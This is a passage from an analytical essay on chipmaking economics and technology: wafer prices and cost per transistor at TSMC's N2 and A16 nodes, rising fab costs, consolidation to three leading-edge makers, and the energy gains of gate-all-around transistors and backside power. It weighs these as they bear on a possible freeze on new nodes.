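The break-even N3 price is $30,000 ÷ 1.15, or about $26,100, which is within TechNode's range. PhoneArena mixed up the reports by applying the reported increase of 10% to 20% to the older N3 price of $20,000, which would put an N2 wafer at $22,000 to $24,000. The cost per transistor would then change by between −4% and +4%.

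Scotten Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, doubted both the higher N3 price and the N2 price. After analyzing TSMC's accounts, he concluded that high-volume customers paid thousands of dollars less than $20,000 for an N3 wafer. He also expected the average N2 price to be below $30,000. But if an N3 wafer costs $18,000, an N2 wafer would have to sell for less than $20,700 to keep the cost per transistor from rising. That cost therefore seems more likely to rise than fall at N2, though the size of the rise is very uncertain.

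It is uncertain whether the rumoured wafer price of $45,000 applies to A16. The original Taiwanese report referred only to "more advanced nodes", and Tom's Hardware inferred that this meant A16. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per-wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) instead attaches the figure to the 1.4 nm process. If an N2 wafer costs $30,000, A16 would cost more per transistor than N2 at any wafer price above about $33,000. A16 also moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which adds several manufacturing steps.

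Without using wafer prices, Hutcheson concludes that the cost per transistor rises at A16. At 4% inflation, costs rise 8.2% in two years, more than a 7% density gain can offset, so the cost per transistor has to rise even if the process gets no more complicated. But that rise is only about 1% in nominal dollars, and after adjusting for inflation, the same assumptions give a fall of nearly 7%. Any real increase has to come from A16's added complexity.

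Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds a much larger increase. His model puts the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip at about $5.40 on N5 and about $11 on A16, with a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens. He is more confident about the direction than the level. The rumoured wafer prices allow a rough check. They rise 2.8-fold, from $16,000 on N5 to $45,000 on A16, while density rises about 1.6-fold if N3E raised it by 30%. Each transistor then costs about 1.7 times as much, which takes Bajarin's N5 figure to a little over $9 per billion. That is within his range for A16 but below his central estimate, and it would be lower if the $45,000 price is for a later node.

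His starting point also shows how much yield and usable area affect cost. At Jones's density for N5, a 300-millimetre wafer, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, would hold about 13 trillion transistors. At $16,000 per wafer, that is only $1.20 per billion transistors. Bajarin's figure is more than four times higher, probably because large AI chips have less dense layouts, leave more of the wafer's edge unused and are more often defective. For chips that large, better yield could easily matter more than the density gain from a new node.

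### TSMC's costs and TSMC's prices

A wafer's price includes the foundry's profit. PhoneArena reports that TSMC was aiming for a gross margin of 53%, the share of revenue left after production costs. At that margin, a $30,000 wafer would cost about $14,100 to make. If TSMC raised the margin to 60% with costs unchanged, the price would rise 17.5%, which would more than cancel N2's density gain.

TSMC is in a strong position to charge more. In the second quarter of 2025 it had about 70% of foundry revenue, against 7% for Samsung, and its advanced fabs were running at full capacity. TrendForce relays a report that attributes the rising price of 2 nm wafers partly to this market power. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a TSMC customer, defended an increase as natural given the value of what TSMC makes. Jones thought a wafer price of $30,000 would push customers toward Intel and Samsung.

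His 2020 slides allow a comparison of cost and price for an older node, 7 nm. He calculated that a 7 nm wafer costs about 18 times as much when 100 wafers share a mask set as when 100,000 do. That ratio and his mask price imply a wafer cost of about $6,000, excluding masks. The rumoured price in 2018 was $10,000, which would leave a margin of about 40%. This margin is a rough estimate because the cost and price come from different years and different kinds of source.

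This distinction affects the 2026 figures too. Bajarin calls his result a manufacturing cost but says it varies with wafer pricing, so it may include some of TSMC's profit. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) models costs and prices separately and accounts for whether a fab's equipment is already paid for. This approach is better for judging a freeze, because a price can fall when a shortage ends even if the technology does not change.

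### From transistors to AI computing

The logic chip is a small part of what an AI developer pays for. Suppose an accelerator has 100 billion transistors and sells for $25,000. At Bajarin's N5 figure, the logic would cost $540, or about 2% of the price. At his A16 figure, it would cost $1,100. If the manufacturer passed on only the extra $560, the price would rise by a little over 2%. To keep a gross margin of 75%, close to the one Bajarin reports for GPUs, the manufacturer would have to raise the price by about 9%. In both cases, an accelerator that did 10% more work would still deliver cheaper computation, even though each transistor cost twice as much.

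Most of the remaining production cost goes to stacked memory, packaging and other parts, and the owner also pays for electricity and a building. Bajarin notes that large buyers now judge hardware by how much a whole system produces per watt and per dollar. Designers can improve these ratios without a new node, as they did by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

### What is left for a freeze to stop

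If transistors on new nodes cost the same or more, a node freeze gives up little or no saving in cost per transistor. That should make a freeze easier to accept, but it also weakens the argument that a freeze would keep dangerous capabilities out of reach of small groups. N2 and A16 mainly offer lower power use and higher speed, at a premium price. These benefits are worth most to companies filling very large data centres, so a node freeze would probably hold back the biggest developers more than small ones waiting for prices to drop.

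A node freeze might make transistors cheaper for a while. Fabs on the last permitted node would pay off their equipment and improve their yields, and TSMC's rivals would have time to catch up. If competition pushed TSMC's margin from 53% down to 40%, wafer prices would fall by 22% without any technical progress. But companies might build fewer fabs if they expected no new node, which would keep chips scarce and hold prices up.

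A performance freeze would still block many improvements, because better accelerator designs can cut the price of computing while transistor costs stay flat. It would also leave a loophole, possibly a large one, because companies could cut the price of an unchanged chip. A company that spends $6,250 to make a $25,000 accelerator could double its price-performance by halving the price, and still make a gross profit of $6,250 per chip.

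## Fab costs and the shrinking number of leading-edge chipmakers

A company has to pay for a fab before it can sell any wafers from it. A new fab cost about $200 million in 1980, and a leading-edge one now costs nearly $30 billion. Most chipmakers have stopped competing at the leading edge, which is the main reason to think that a freeze is getting easier. A government that wanted to stop new nodes would now have to deal with about three companies, down from some twenty around 2000.

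### Rock's law and real fab costs

Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. Gordon Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, and some people call it Moore's second law. People in the industry joked that rising fab costs would eventually end Moore's law.

The table compares the law with estimates from The Fab's *Running Faster?*, an unsigned online history of chipmaking, from the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, and from Ben Bajarin's 2026 analysis of foundry costs. Amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

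| Year | Estimated cost of a new fab | Rock's law, starting from 1980 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | The Fab |
| 1995 | over $2 billion | $2.7 billion | The Fab, citing Moore |
| 2003 | $2 billion | $11 billion | *Slowing Moore's Law* |
| 2010 | $5 billion | $36 billion | *Slowing Moore's Law* |
| 2018 (7 nm) | $10–15 billion | $145 billion | The Fab |
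| 2020 (3 nm) | $15–20 billion | $205 billion | The Fab |
| 2026 (2 nm) | $28–30 billion | $580 billion | Bajarin |

Until 1995 the cost of a fab doubled about every four and a half years, roughly in line with Rock's law. The cost then levelled off, and in 2003 the consultancy VLSI Research estimated that a fab still cost about the same as in the late 1990s. By then fabs processed 40 or 50 wafers an hour, up from 20 in the early 1990s. Since 2003 the cost has doubled about every six years. US consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so over the whole period the real cost has doubled only about every nine years.

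These comparisons are rough because fabs differ in size. Bajarin avoids this problem by fixing output at 50,000 wafers a month. That much capacity cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and A16, an increase of 75% to 88%. If N3E raised transistor density by 30% to 56% and N2 by another 15%, capital cost per transistor has stayed about level or risen by up to a quarter.

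An expensive fab can still be a good investment. A 2003 article quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law* pointed out that a $100 billion fab would be worth building if its transistors were cheap enough to undercut those of a $10 billion rival. That was a good answer to Rock's law as long as each node made transistors cheaper. On the newest nodes, a chipmaker instead needs customers who will pay extra for speed and lower power use.

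### Lithography and other equipment

*The Fab* attributes most of the increase to lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto a wafer with light. For years the best machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, much longer than the features they had to print, and after 28 nm fabs needed extra exposures to print them. These took up machine time, so a fab had to buy more machines to finish the same number of wafers.

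Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and need fewer exposures than older scanners. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A lithography machine cost about $40 million in 2009, the first EUV scanners in production fabs cost about $180 million a decade later, and the newest type, High-NA, costs around $400 million, according to Shilov (2026). Intel already uses High-NA scanners to make some of its laptop processors in volume (Intel, 2026).

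But scanners account for only part of the cost. According to The Fab, a fully equipped fab has 10 to 20 EUV scanners. At $180 million each, they cost $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion, which is between a tenth and a quarter of a fab priced at $15 billion to $20 billion. The rest pays for thousands of other machines and a building with extremely clean air and water. Chipmakers used to save money by reusing old equipment at each new node. Bajarin estimates that they reused 60% to 70% of it at the last major transition but can reuse much less now, because gate-all-around transistors and backside power need different tools.

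### From twenty manufacturers to three

*Slowing Moore's Law* cites a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers at the 130 nm node and five at 22/20 nm. It also quotes an article that counts 14 at 90 nm and nine at 45 nm. By 2020 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still ran leading-edge processes, while China's SMIC was some way behind and trying to catch up. Memory production has also consolidated, and three companies now make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the main working memory of computers.

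GlobalFoundries was one of the last chipmakers to leave the leading edge. AMD, which designs processors, created the company in 2009 by spinning off fabs it could not afford to keep up to date. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund took over the fabs, and IBM later paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take IBM's chip plants. Before leaving, GlobalFoundries had announced a 7 nm node and begun preparing its site in Malta, New York, for EUV scanners.

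On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries' chief executive, Tom Caulfield, stopped the company's 7 nm work indefinitely. According to The Fab, GlobalFoundries would have had to spend another $2 billion to $4 billion to reach 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, the output at which it could hope to recover its investment. Only a handful of customers wanted such chips, and all of them already dealt with TSMC. AMD, the largest, moved its orders there. A year earlier, Caulfield's predecessor had estimated that a complete 7 nm fab would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, so the additional spending was only a fraction of the full price. The shortage of customers seems to have mattered at least as much as the cost of the equipment. United Microelectronics, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, also decided not to go below 14 nm.

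Customers were scarce partly because designing a chip had become so expensive. The consultancy IBS estimates that a design costs $40 million at 28 nm, $217 million at 7 nm and $590 million at 3 nm. Other analysts disputed IBS's estimates of transistor costs, and its design estimates may also be too high. But if they are roughly right, a company that sells 300,000 chips made at 3 nm would have to recover almost $2,000 per chip for the design alone. A company that sells a million AI accelerators at $25,000 each would have to recover $590 per chip, or about 2% of the price. High design costs therefore drive out small customers but do little to discourage the makers of AI chips.

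### Intel's warning about 14A

In July 2025 it looked as if the number of leading-edge chipmakers might fall from three to two. Intel was starting production on its 18A node and developing the next one, 14A. It warned in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it "may pause or discontinue" 14A and later nodes if it could not find a significant outside customer, as CRN's *Intel's Earnings Bombshell* reported. Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue* quotes Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as saying that Intel could earn a reasonable return on nodes up to 18A by making only its own products, but that 14A required too much capital for that. Intel's annual revenue was then more than $50 billion.

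Intel attracted investors before it secured customers. The US government took a 10% stake in August 2025, and Nvidia followed with $5 billion. Intel (2025) also reported an investment by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. In January 2026, two companies were looking at 14A test chips, but neither had committed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel says it has two prospective customers for 14A*. In April, Elon Musk said that Terafab, a factory project involving Intel and his own companies, would use both 18A and 14A (Kundu, 2026, *Intel says 14A is on track for 2028 risk production*).

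Then in July 2026 Tan announced that Intel had decided to "fully commit" to making 14A in high volume in 2028, a year earlier than he had said in May. He cited progress with outside customers and stronger demand for Intel's own products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*. NDTV Profit's *Intel's Rosy Results Still Leave Questions About Customers* reported that no large outside customer had signed a contract at that point. The first such customer came in November 2026, for a version of 18A, and Intel did not name it, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*.

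So Intel went ahead before it had publicly met its own condition. Demand for its own products is easier to verify. Its data-centre revenue grew 59% in the second quarter of 2026 and 78% in the third, because companies that run AI systems also need ordinary processors. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes how Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Intel raised its 2026 capital budget from $18 billion to more than $20 billion (TrendForce, *Intel Pulls Forward 14A Timeline by One Year*, 2026) and sold $23 billion of new shares (Intel, 2026).

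Intel took only a year to go from threatening to drop 14A to committing to it, and a fall in demand might reverse the decision just as fast. Its foundry business lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026), and its shares lost more than half their value between the end of September and mid-November.

### Gwern's case for regulating fabs

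In 2012 Gwern used the economics of fabs to argue that governments could slow computing down. *Slowing Moore's Law* is mainly about brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. Emulation might take anywhere from 10^18 to 10^43 operations a second, on the estimates the essay uses, so slower hardware would delay it more than it would delay an AI that depends on better algorithms. The argument runs as follows:

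1. Some kinds of AI need a great deal of computing power, so the pace of Moore's law affects which kind appears first, and when.
2. Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips, in a small number of huge plants.
3. The industry is concentrated because large fabs are much cheaper per chip. If regulation drove production into many small fabs, chips would become more expensive, and progress would slow down anyway.
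4. A competitive fab is hard to hide, since it needs a very large building, enormous amounts of pure water and as much as 65 megawatts of electricity.
5. A government or group of governments could therefore slow Moore's law by regulating a few sites.

Gwern did not claim to have shown that anyone should do this, and warned that more expensive computing would hurt poor countries. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas had earlier proposed a ban on making faster chips, but later decided that restricting hardware would not work.

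Some of Gwern's evidence comes from accidents. In December 2010 a voltage drop lasting less than a tenth of a second cut a Toshiba flash-memory plant's output for the quarter by a fifth. The 2011 floods in Thailand hit a region with about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing capacity. The price of storage had been halving every year, but it rose after the floods, and the backup company Backblaze did not get back to its pre-flood cost per gigabyte for two years. Gwern predicted that a dollar would buy about 79 gigabytes by August 2014 if the old rate of improvement resumed, but it bought 33. The lost progress had not been made up by then, though the floods may not be the whole explanation. Mergers had also left only three hard-drive manufacturers, which had less reason to cut prices.

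The third and fourth steps have held up well. Fabs are larger and fewer than in 2012, and nobody has found a cheap way to make advanced chips on a small scale. The link to AI is weaker. Gwern expected that if research stopped, price cuts from existing fabs would soon run out, but the switch to numbers with fewer bits has since shown that AI chips can improve a great deal without a new node. Regulating fabs could probably stop transistor scaling without stopping the growth of AI computing.

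### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Gwern compared slowing Moore's law with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. People in the 1940s expected dozens of countries to have the bomb, yet fewer than ten do. A secret chip programme would be harder than a secret bomb programme, because it would have to keep surpassing the best chips in the world, whereas a rogue state needs only one crude bomb.

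A reader replied in 2012 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked because it suited the countries that enforced it. It put no controls on the five states that already made nuclear weapons, and all five gained from keeping others out. Many of the countries best able to build a bomb already had American protection. A treaty against better chips, however, would restrict the leading producers themselves. Every country that signed would lose something immediately, as with cuts in carbon emissions, and any country that stayed out would gain an advantage. The reader expected that the main producers would never agree, and that China would carry on even if they did.

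One participant in the same discussion answered that a country gains little from having its own advanced fabs, because chips are easy to trade and most of their value goes to the buyers. That may have been reasonable in 2012, but TSMC now keeps about two-thirds of its revenue as gross profit and Nvidia about three-quarters.

The objection is a good one, but it leaves out what a signatory gets in return. A government that was seriously afraid of advanced AI would give up better chips in exchange for some assurance that its rivals had done the same. It would also give up less than it would have in 2012, because a new node used to double transistor density and TSMC's N2 raises it by about 15%. Governments that are not afraid of AI don't have this reason to sign, and for them the nuclear comparison fails in the way the reader described. The closest match to the nuclear treaty is a policy like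 the American export controls on China, in which the leaders hold others back while they keep improving their own chips.

### Research effort

Fabs are only part of what a new node costs. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper calculates the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Since the rate of improvement stayed about the same, progress per researcher must have fallen by nearly 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

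If that trend continues and research budgets stay flat, a doubling that takes two years now will take four years a decade from now. If budgets also fell by half, it would take eight. A government might therefore be able to slow transistor scaling without a ban if it could keep research spending from growing. Gwern listed withdrawing research subsidies as one of the milder options, though it would do little while chipmakers can easily pay for research themselves.

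A country that wanted to cheat on a freeze by secretly going beyond the last legal node would need a very large research staff as well as a fab. Catching up to a known node is easier, because the violator knows that it works and can hire people who built it. If AI systems take over much of the research, the number of human researchers will no longer be a good measure of how hard progress is.

### Who pays for the next fab

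Forecasters have predicted the economic end of Moore's law before. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes an analyst who expected new nodes to become too expensive for volume production from 2014. It also quotes a 2011 paper by Rupp and Selberherr, who assumed that a fab could not cost more than a fixed share of the world's economic output. Progress would begin to slow in 2015 if the limit were 0.01%, and around 2025 if it were 0.03%. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so those limits correspond to $12 billion and $36 billion. Fab costs passed the lower limit years ago, and the cost of a 2 nm fab is not far below the higher one.

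Bajarin thinks that without AI the rising cost would have imposed "a much harder ceiling" on new nodes. AI developers can pay more because transistors are such a small part of their costs, and their demand has become important to TSMC. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips among other products, supplied 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Smartphones supplied 21%. Revenue for the quarter was $46.7 billion, so high-performance computing brought in almost $32 billion, slightly more than the price of a 2 nm fab.

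TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026, and to spend more from 2026 to 2028 than it did in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The 2026 budget would pay for about two 2 nm fabs, although some of it goes to packaging and other work.

Much of the money comes through Nvidia. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Its profit that quarter was $65.3 billion, enough to build two 2 nm fabs. It also places orders years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers have reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Most of the latest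 increase is for memory, so it helps memory makers more than TSMC.

Whether a company can afford a fab depends on its size. In 2010, a $5 billion fab cost about 11% of Intel's annual revenue, 36% of TSMC's and more than 140% of GlobalFoundries'. A $29 billion fab now costs about 16% of TSMC's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and 44% of Intel's. Fabs have therefore become easier for TSMC to afford, even though each costs about six times as much.

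Fab costs are unlikely to stop TSMC from building new fabs soon. Even if its revenue stopped growing and fab costs kept doubling every six years, it would take about seven years for a new fab to cost 36% of TSMC's annual revenue, the share it managed in 2010. If TSMC lost half of its high-performance computing revenue, a fab would cost about 24% of the remaining total. Intel is much closer to the economic limit, and if any chipmaker reaches it in the next few years, the most likely result is that TSMC has one fewer competitor.

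Falling demand is the larger risk to new nodes. TSMC will not build a fab, even one it can afford, unless it expects enough orders to fill it. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading company eToro, says that if big buyers slowed their spending, for lack of funds or because AI labs were developing new models more slowly, "chipmakers would feel it quickly". A treaty that limited AI training might therefore also slow transistor scaling, even if it didn't mention fabs, because it would reduce the revenue that pays for them.

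### Would three companies resist a freeze?

Having few chipmakers makes a freeze easier to monitor. Inspectors would have to watch the leading-edge sites of TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and could check ASML's deliveries to see whether anyone else was buying the newest scanners. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands have legal power over these four companies, so those governments could together enforce a node freeze everywhere except China.

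Getting those governments to agree to a freeze could be difficult. One of twenty companies in an industry has only a modest reason to fight a new rule, but TSMC would bear a large part of the cost of a freeze and is rich enough to fight it. Gwern expected Chinese chipmakers to become big enough to defeat any such agreement, and the same reasoning applies to companies elsewhere. The US government also owns part of Intel, so freezing nodes would reduce the value of its own shares.

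The companies would resist some kinds of freeze more than others. TSMC's 2 nm node brought in only 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Under a node freeze, TSMC could keep selling wafers made on that node and all older ones, and would mainly lose its lead as Samsung and Intel caught up. Samsung might benefit. Intel would gain time too, but would have to write off its work on 14A. A production halt would hurt all of them far more. It would end sales of new AI accelerators, which probably make up most of TSMC's high-performance computing business and nearly all of Nvidia's, and would leave Nvidia with hundreds of billions of dollars in orders it could no longer use.

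Chipmakers are most likely to accept a freeze when demand is weak and new fabs look like a bad investment, but they would probably be slowing down then anyway. Intel, for example, might have welcomed a node freeze in the summer of 2025, because it would have spared the company an investment that it doubted it could earn back. A year later, Intel was raising money to build faster.

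## Gate-all-around transistors and backside power

The fabs that TSMC, Samsung and Intel are now paying for replace the FinFET with the gate-all-around transistor, whose gate surrounds the channel on all four sides. Some of these fabs also supply current through wires on the back of the wafer. Both changes save a good deal of energy but add little density, so a node freeze imposed at the end of 2026 would mainly give up energy savings, whereas one imposed in 2000 would also have given up large gains in density.

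### Why the FinFET ran out

When a transistor is off, its gate maintains an energy barrier between the source, where current enters the channel, and the drain, where it leaves. The drain's voltage lowers this barrier, but only slightly in a long channel, because the drain is far from the source. As the channel gets shorter, the drain's electric field reaches more of it, and current leaks through even though the transistor is off.

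A common approximation for how far the drain's influence reaches is:

λ = √(3 × channel thickness × insulator thickness ÷ n)

Here λ is the distance over which the influence fades, and n is the number of sides on which the gate controls the channel. The 3 is the ratio of silicon's permittivity to that of silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator. To keep leakage low, the channel has to be several times as long as λ.

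Suppose a fin is 7 nanometres thick and its insulator is equivalent to 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide. The gate covers three sides, but the top is so narrow that n is close to 2, which makes λ about 3.2 nanometres. If the channel has to be five times as long as λ, it cannot be shorter than about 16 nanometres. A thinner fin would allow a shorter channel, but fins are tall, free-standing walls, and fabs struggle to make them much thinner without making them uneven. Charge also moves less easily through a very thin fin. Some current can also pass under the gate, because the gate does not reach the base of the fin.

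Fins caused a second problem, because designers can only use whole ones. Giving a transistor slightly more current requires another fin, which takes up space. According to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, some customers of its 3 nm family can save 9% of the area by switching from a mix of three-fin and two-fin transistors to two-fin transistors throughout, provided they have a version of the process in which two fins are fast enough.

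### Surrounding the channel

To make a gate-all-around transistor, a fab deposits alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and cuts them into strips. It then dissolves the silicon-germanium and fills the gaps with insulator and gate metal. This leaves a stack of thin silicon sheets, usually three or four, with the gate wrapped around each one. The design removes the fin base, through which current could leak.

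The sheets can also be thinner and more even than fins, because depositing a layer is easier to control than etching a fin. With a sheet 5 nanometres thick, the formula gives a channel as short as about 14 nanometres, even counting only the gate's control through the two broad faces. A square wire of the same thickness, with the gate acting equally on all four sides, could have a channel of about 10 nanometres. Chipmakers use sheets rather than wires because a wide sheet carries more current.

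Better control lets the transistor run at a lower voltage because it brings S, the change in gate voltage that alters leakage tenfold, closer to its minimum of about 60 millivolts. IBM reached 70 millivolts with experimental sheet transistors, according to the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026), a summary of papers from one of the main chip conferences. If a FinFET with an S of 80 millivolts needs a threshold of 0.30 volts, a transistor with an S of 70 millivolts can have a threshold of about 0.26 volts without leaking more. The supply voltage could then fall by the same amount, say from 0.75 to 0.71 volts, which would cut switching energy by about 10%.

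Sheets also let designers adjust a transistor's width without adding or removing whole fins. A fin 50 nanometres tall and 5 thick has about 105 nanometres of surface for current to flow along, measured around the fin, so designers can only choose widths of 105, 210, 315 and so on. Three sheets, each 5 nanometres thick, give 150 nanometres if they are 20 wide and 270 if they are 40 wide. Designers can use wide sheets in the few circuits that limit a chip's speed, and narrow sheets, which use less power, nearly everywhere else. TSMC sells this option under the name NanoFlex. On its N2P node, a refined version of N2, NanoFlex improves energy efficiency by 12% without making the logic any denser, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026).

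### Moving the power supply to the back

On a conventional chip, the transistors lie beneath more than a dozen layers of metal wiring, which are thick at the top and extremely fine at the bottom. Current passes down through all of these layers to reach the transistors, and the wires that carry it share space with the signal wires.

Thinner wires lose more voltage. Dividing a wire's width and thickness by 1.4 halves its cross-section and doubles its resistance per millimetre. In the finest wires resistance rises even faster, because electrons scatter off the sides. The voltage lost equals current multiplied by resistance, and AI chips draw large currents. A chip that uses 700 watts at 0.7 volts draws 1,000 amperes, so a resistance of only 50 millionths of an ohm lowers the voltage by 0.05 volts. The designer then has to supply 0.75 volts to make sure that every transistor gets 0.70. Transistors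 that receive the full 0.75 volts use about 15% more energy per switching than they need to.

Backside power gives the current a shorter path through thicker wires. The VLSI Symposium (2026) released a diagram of TSMC's process, in which the main steps are:

1. The fab builds the transistors and the signal wiring on the front of the wafer, as before.
2. It attaches a second wafer to the front for support and turns the whole thing over.
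3. It removes almost all the silicon behind the transistors.
4. It makes contacts to the transistors through the thin layer that remains.
5. It adds thick power wires on the back.

Signal wires then have the front to themselves, so designers can often pack the circuits a little closer together.

The extra wafer, the thinning and the second set of wires all cost money. According to EEDesignIt's *TSMC Unveils 1.6nm Process Technology*, TSMC left backside power out of N2P and N2X, two versions of N2, because of the expense. Customers may also have to redesign their circuits.

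Backside power also makes heat harder to remove. The silicon behind the transistors normally spreads heat sideways before it reaches the cooler. Once the fab grinds that silicon away and puts power connections in its place, the heat has to leave through the signal wiring and its insulation. Intel lists lower thermal resistance among the improvements in 18A-P, the refined version of its 18A node, so the problem seems serious enough to justify changing the process.

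### PowerVia and Super Power Rail

Intel was the first to sell chips with backside power. Wccftech's *TSMC A16 Node Promises Speed Boost Power Cut Over 2nm* notes that Intel's version, PowerVia, is part of 18A, the node it uses for its Panther Lake laptop processors. TSMC's version, Super Power Rail, arrives with A16.

PowerVia carries current from the back of the wafer past the side of the transistor to the metal contact on top, then down into the source. This vertical connection takes up some room beside the transistor. Super Power Rail saves that room and shortens the path by touching the source or drain directly from below, but the fab has to hit a target a few dozen nanometres wide from the far side of the silicon. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update* describes Super Power Rail as one of the most intricate backside designs. AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026*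 describes an older approach from imec, a Belgian research centre, that connects the back of the wafer to a power line serving a whole row of logic cells.

TSMC otherwise kept A16's transistors and front-side layout close to those of N2P, which makes it easier for customers to move their designs. Yusuke Ohara's Japanese column *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明!* (大原, 2026) suggests that A16's gains come mainly from the power supply and not from better transistors. The column also compares the number of metal layers, which rose from 15 to 18 when Intel added PowerVia to an earlier node but still totals 19 in TSMC's drawing of A16, though the drawing may be only schematic.

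### What the makers claim

The table lists the makers' own claims for their newest nodes. A designer can have the full speed gain, the full power saving, or part of each, but not both in full.

| Node | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Chip density | Volume production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC N2 | N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.15× | Late 2025 |
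| TSMC N2P | N3E | +18% | −36% | 1.15× | Second half of 2026 |
| TSMC A16 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | 1.07–1.10× | Around the start of 2027 |
| TSMC A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | About 1.2× | Second half of 2028 |
| Intel 18A | Intel 3 | Up to +15% per watt | No separate figure | About 1.3× | 2025 |

The TSMC figures come from the company's own pages, the VLSI summary and heise online's *Global market leader*, which agree closely. TSMC calculates "chip density" for a hypothetical chip that is 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). N2P is 20% denser than N3E for logic alone, compared with 15% for the mixed chip.

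TSMC has also published a 50% gain in energy efficiency for A14 over N2P, which mostly describes the same improvement as its claim of 23% less power, though it looks much larger. Using 23% less power for the same work means doing about 30% more work per joule. The 50% is measured against plain N2P, whereas the 23% is measured against N2P with NanoFlex, which is already 12% more efficient. Against N2P with NanoFlex, the 50% gain becomes about 34% (1.50 / 1.12 = 1.34), fairly close to 30%.

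At the beginning of December 2026, TSMC could make A16 wafers but had not announced volume production. Whether A16 had reached that stage depends on how the term is defined. The VLSI summary from April 2026 scheduled mass production for the fourth quarter of the year. In the same month Kevin Zhang, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said that A16 would be ready for production in 2026 but that he expected volume production to begin in 2027, when customers needed it. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图*, a Chinese news report from 30 November, reported that TSMC described A16 as ready and planned to start large-scale production around the end of the year, with the first chips due about a year later. A freeze on nodes not yet in volume production would probably include A16, which would miss the cutoff by only weeks or months.

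### Seven percent a year

Chipmakers now introduce new nodes and variants so often that the gain from a single step is hard to compare with the past. A yearly rate is more useful:

yearly growth = (new density ÷ old density)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

N3E entered volume production in late 2023, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Uncorks A16 With Super Power Rail*, and N2 followed two years later. The next table uses start dates of the end of 2026 for A16 and the end of 2028 for A14. It converts power savings into work per joule, so a node that uses 20% less power does 25% more work per joule. The last row shows Dennard scaling with a new node every two years.

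| Step | Years | Density gain | Density growth per year | Energy-efficiency growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N3E to N2 | 2 | 1.15× | 7% | 15–20% |
| N3E to A16 | 3 | 1.23–1.27× | 7–8% | 22–25% |
| N2 to A14 | 3 | 1.2× | 6% | 10–13% |
| Dennard scaling | 2 | 2× | 41% | About 65% |

At 7% a year, density doubles in about ten years instead of two. Energy efficiency has slowed less, and at these rates it doubles in three to seven years. The efficiency figures are probably somewhat too high, because TSMC picks the circuit for the comparison and the table multiplies gains that TSMC measured separately. The density figures have the same weakness, so the gap between the two columns is more reliable than either column.

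TSMC now plans for AI chips separately. It intends to offer phone and PC makers a new or improved node every year and data-centre customers a new one every two years. The data-centre nodes, A16 and its successor A12, have backside power. They need to bring larger gains, but their cost matters less. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer for A16, with its Feynman GPUs, and Apple is rumoured to be skipping the node. A phone chip draws much less current, so it benefits less from a better power supply.

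### Memory on the chip

On-chip memory, or SRAM, has been shrinking even more slowly than logic. It stores each bit in a loop of transistors that keep each other on or off, and the two halves of the loop have to match. SRAM already uses some of the smallest transistors on the chip, and the smaller they are, the more a few misplaced atoms can cause a mismatch.

Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* reports that SRAM density rose 6% from N5 to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2. The total increase was 18% between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 3% a year. The 6% may come mostly from the circuits around the memory cells, because Patel and Ahmad found that the N3E cell is the same size as the N5 cell.

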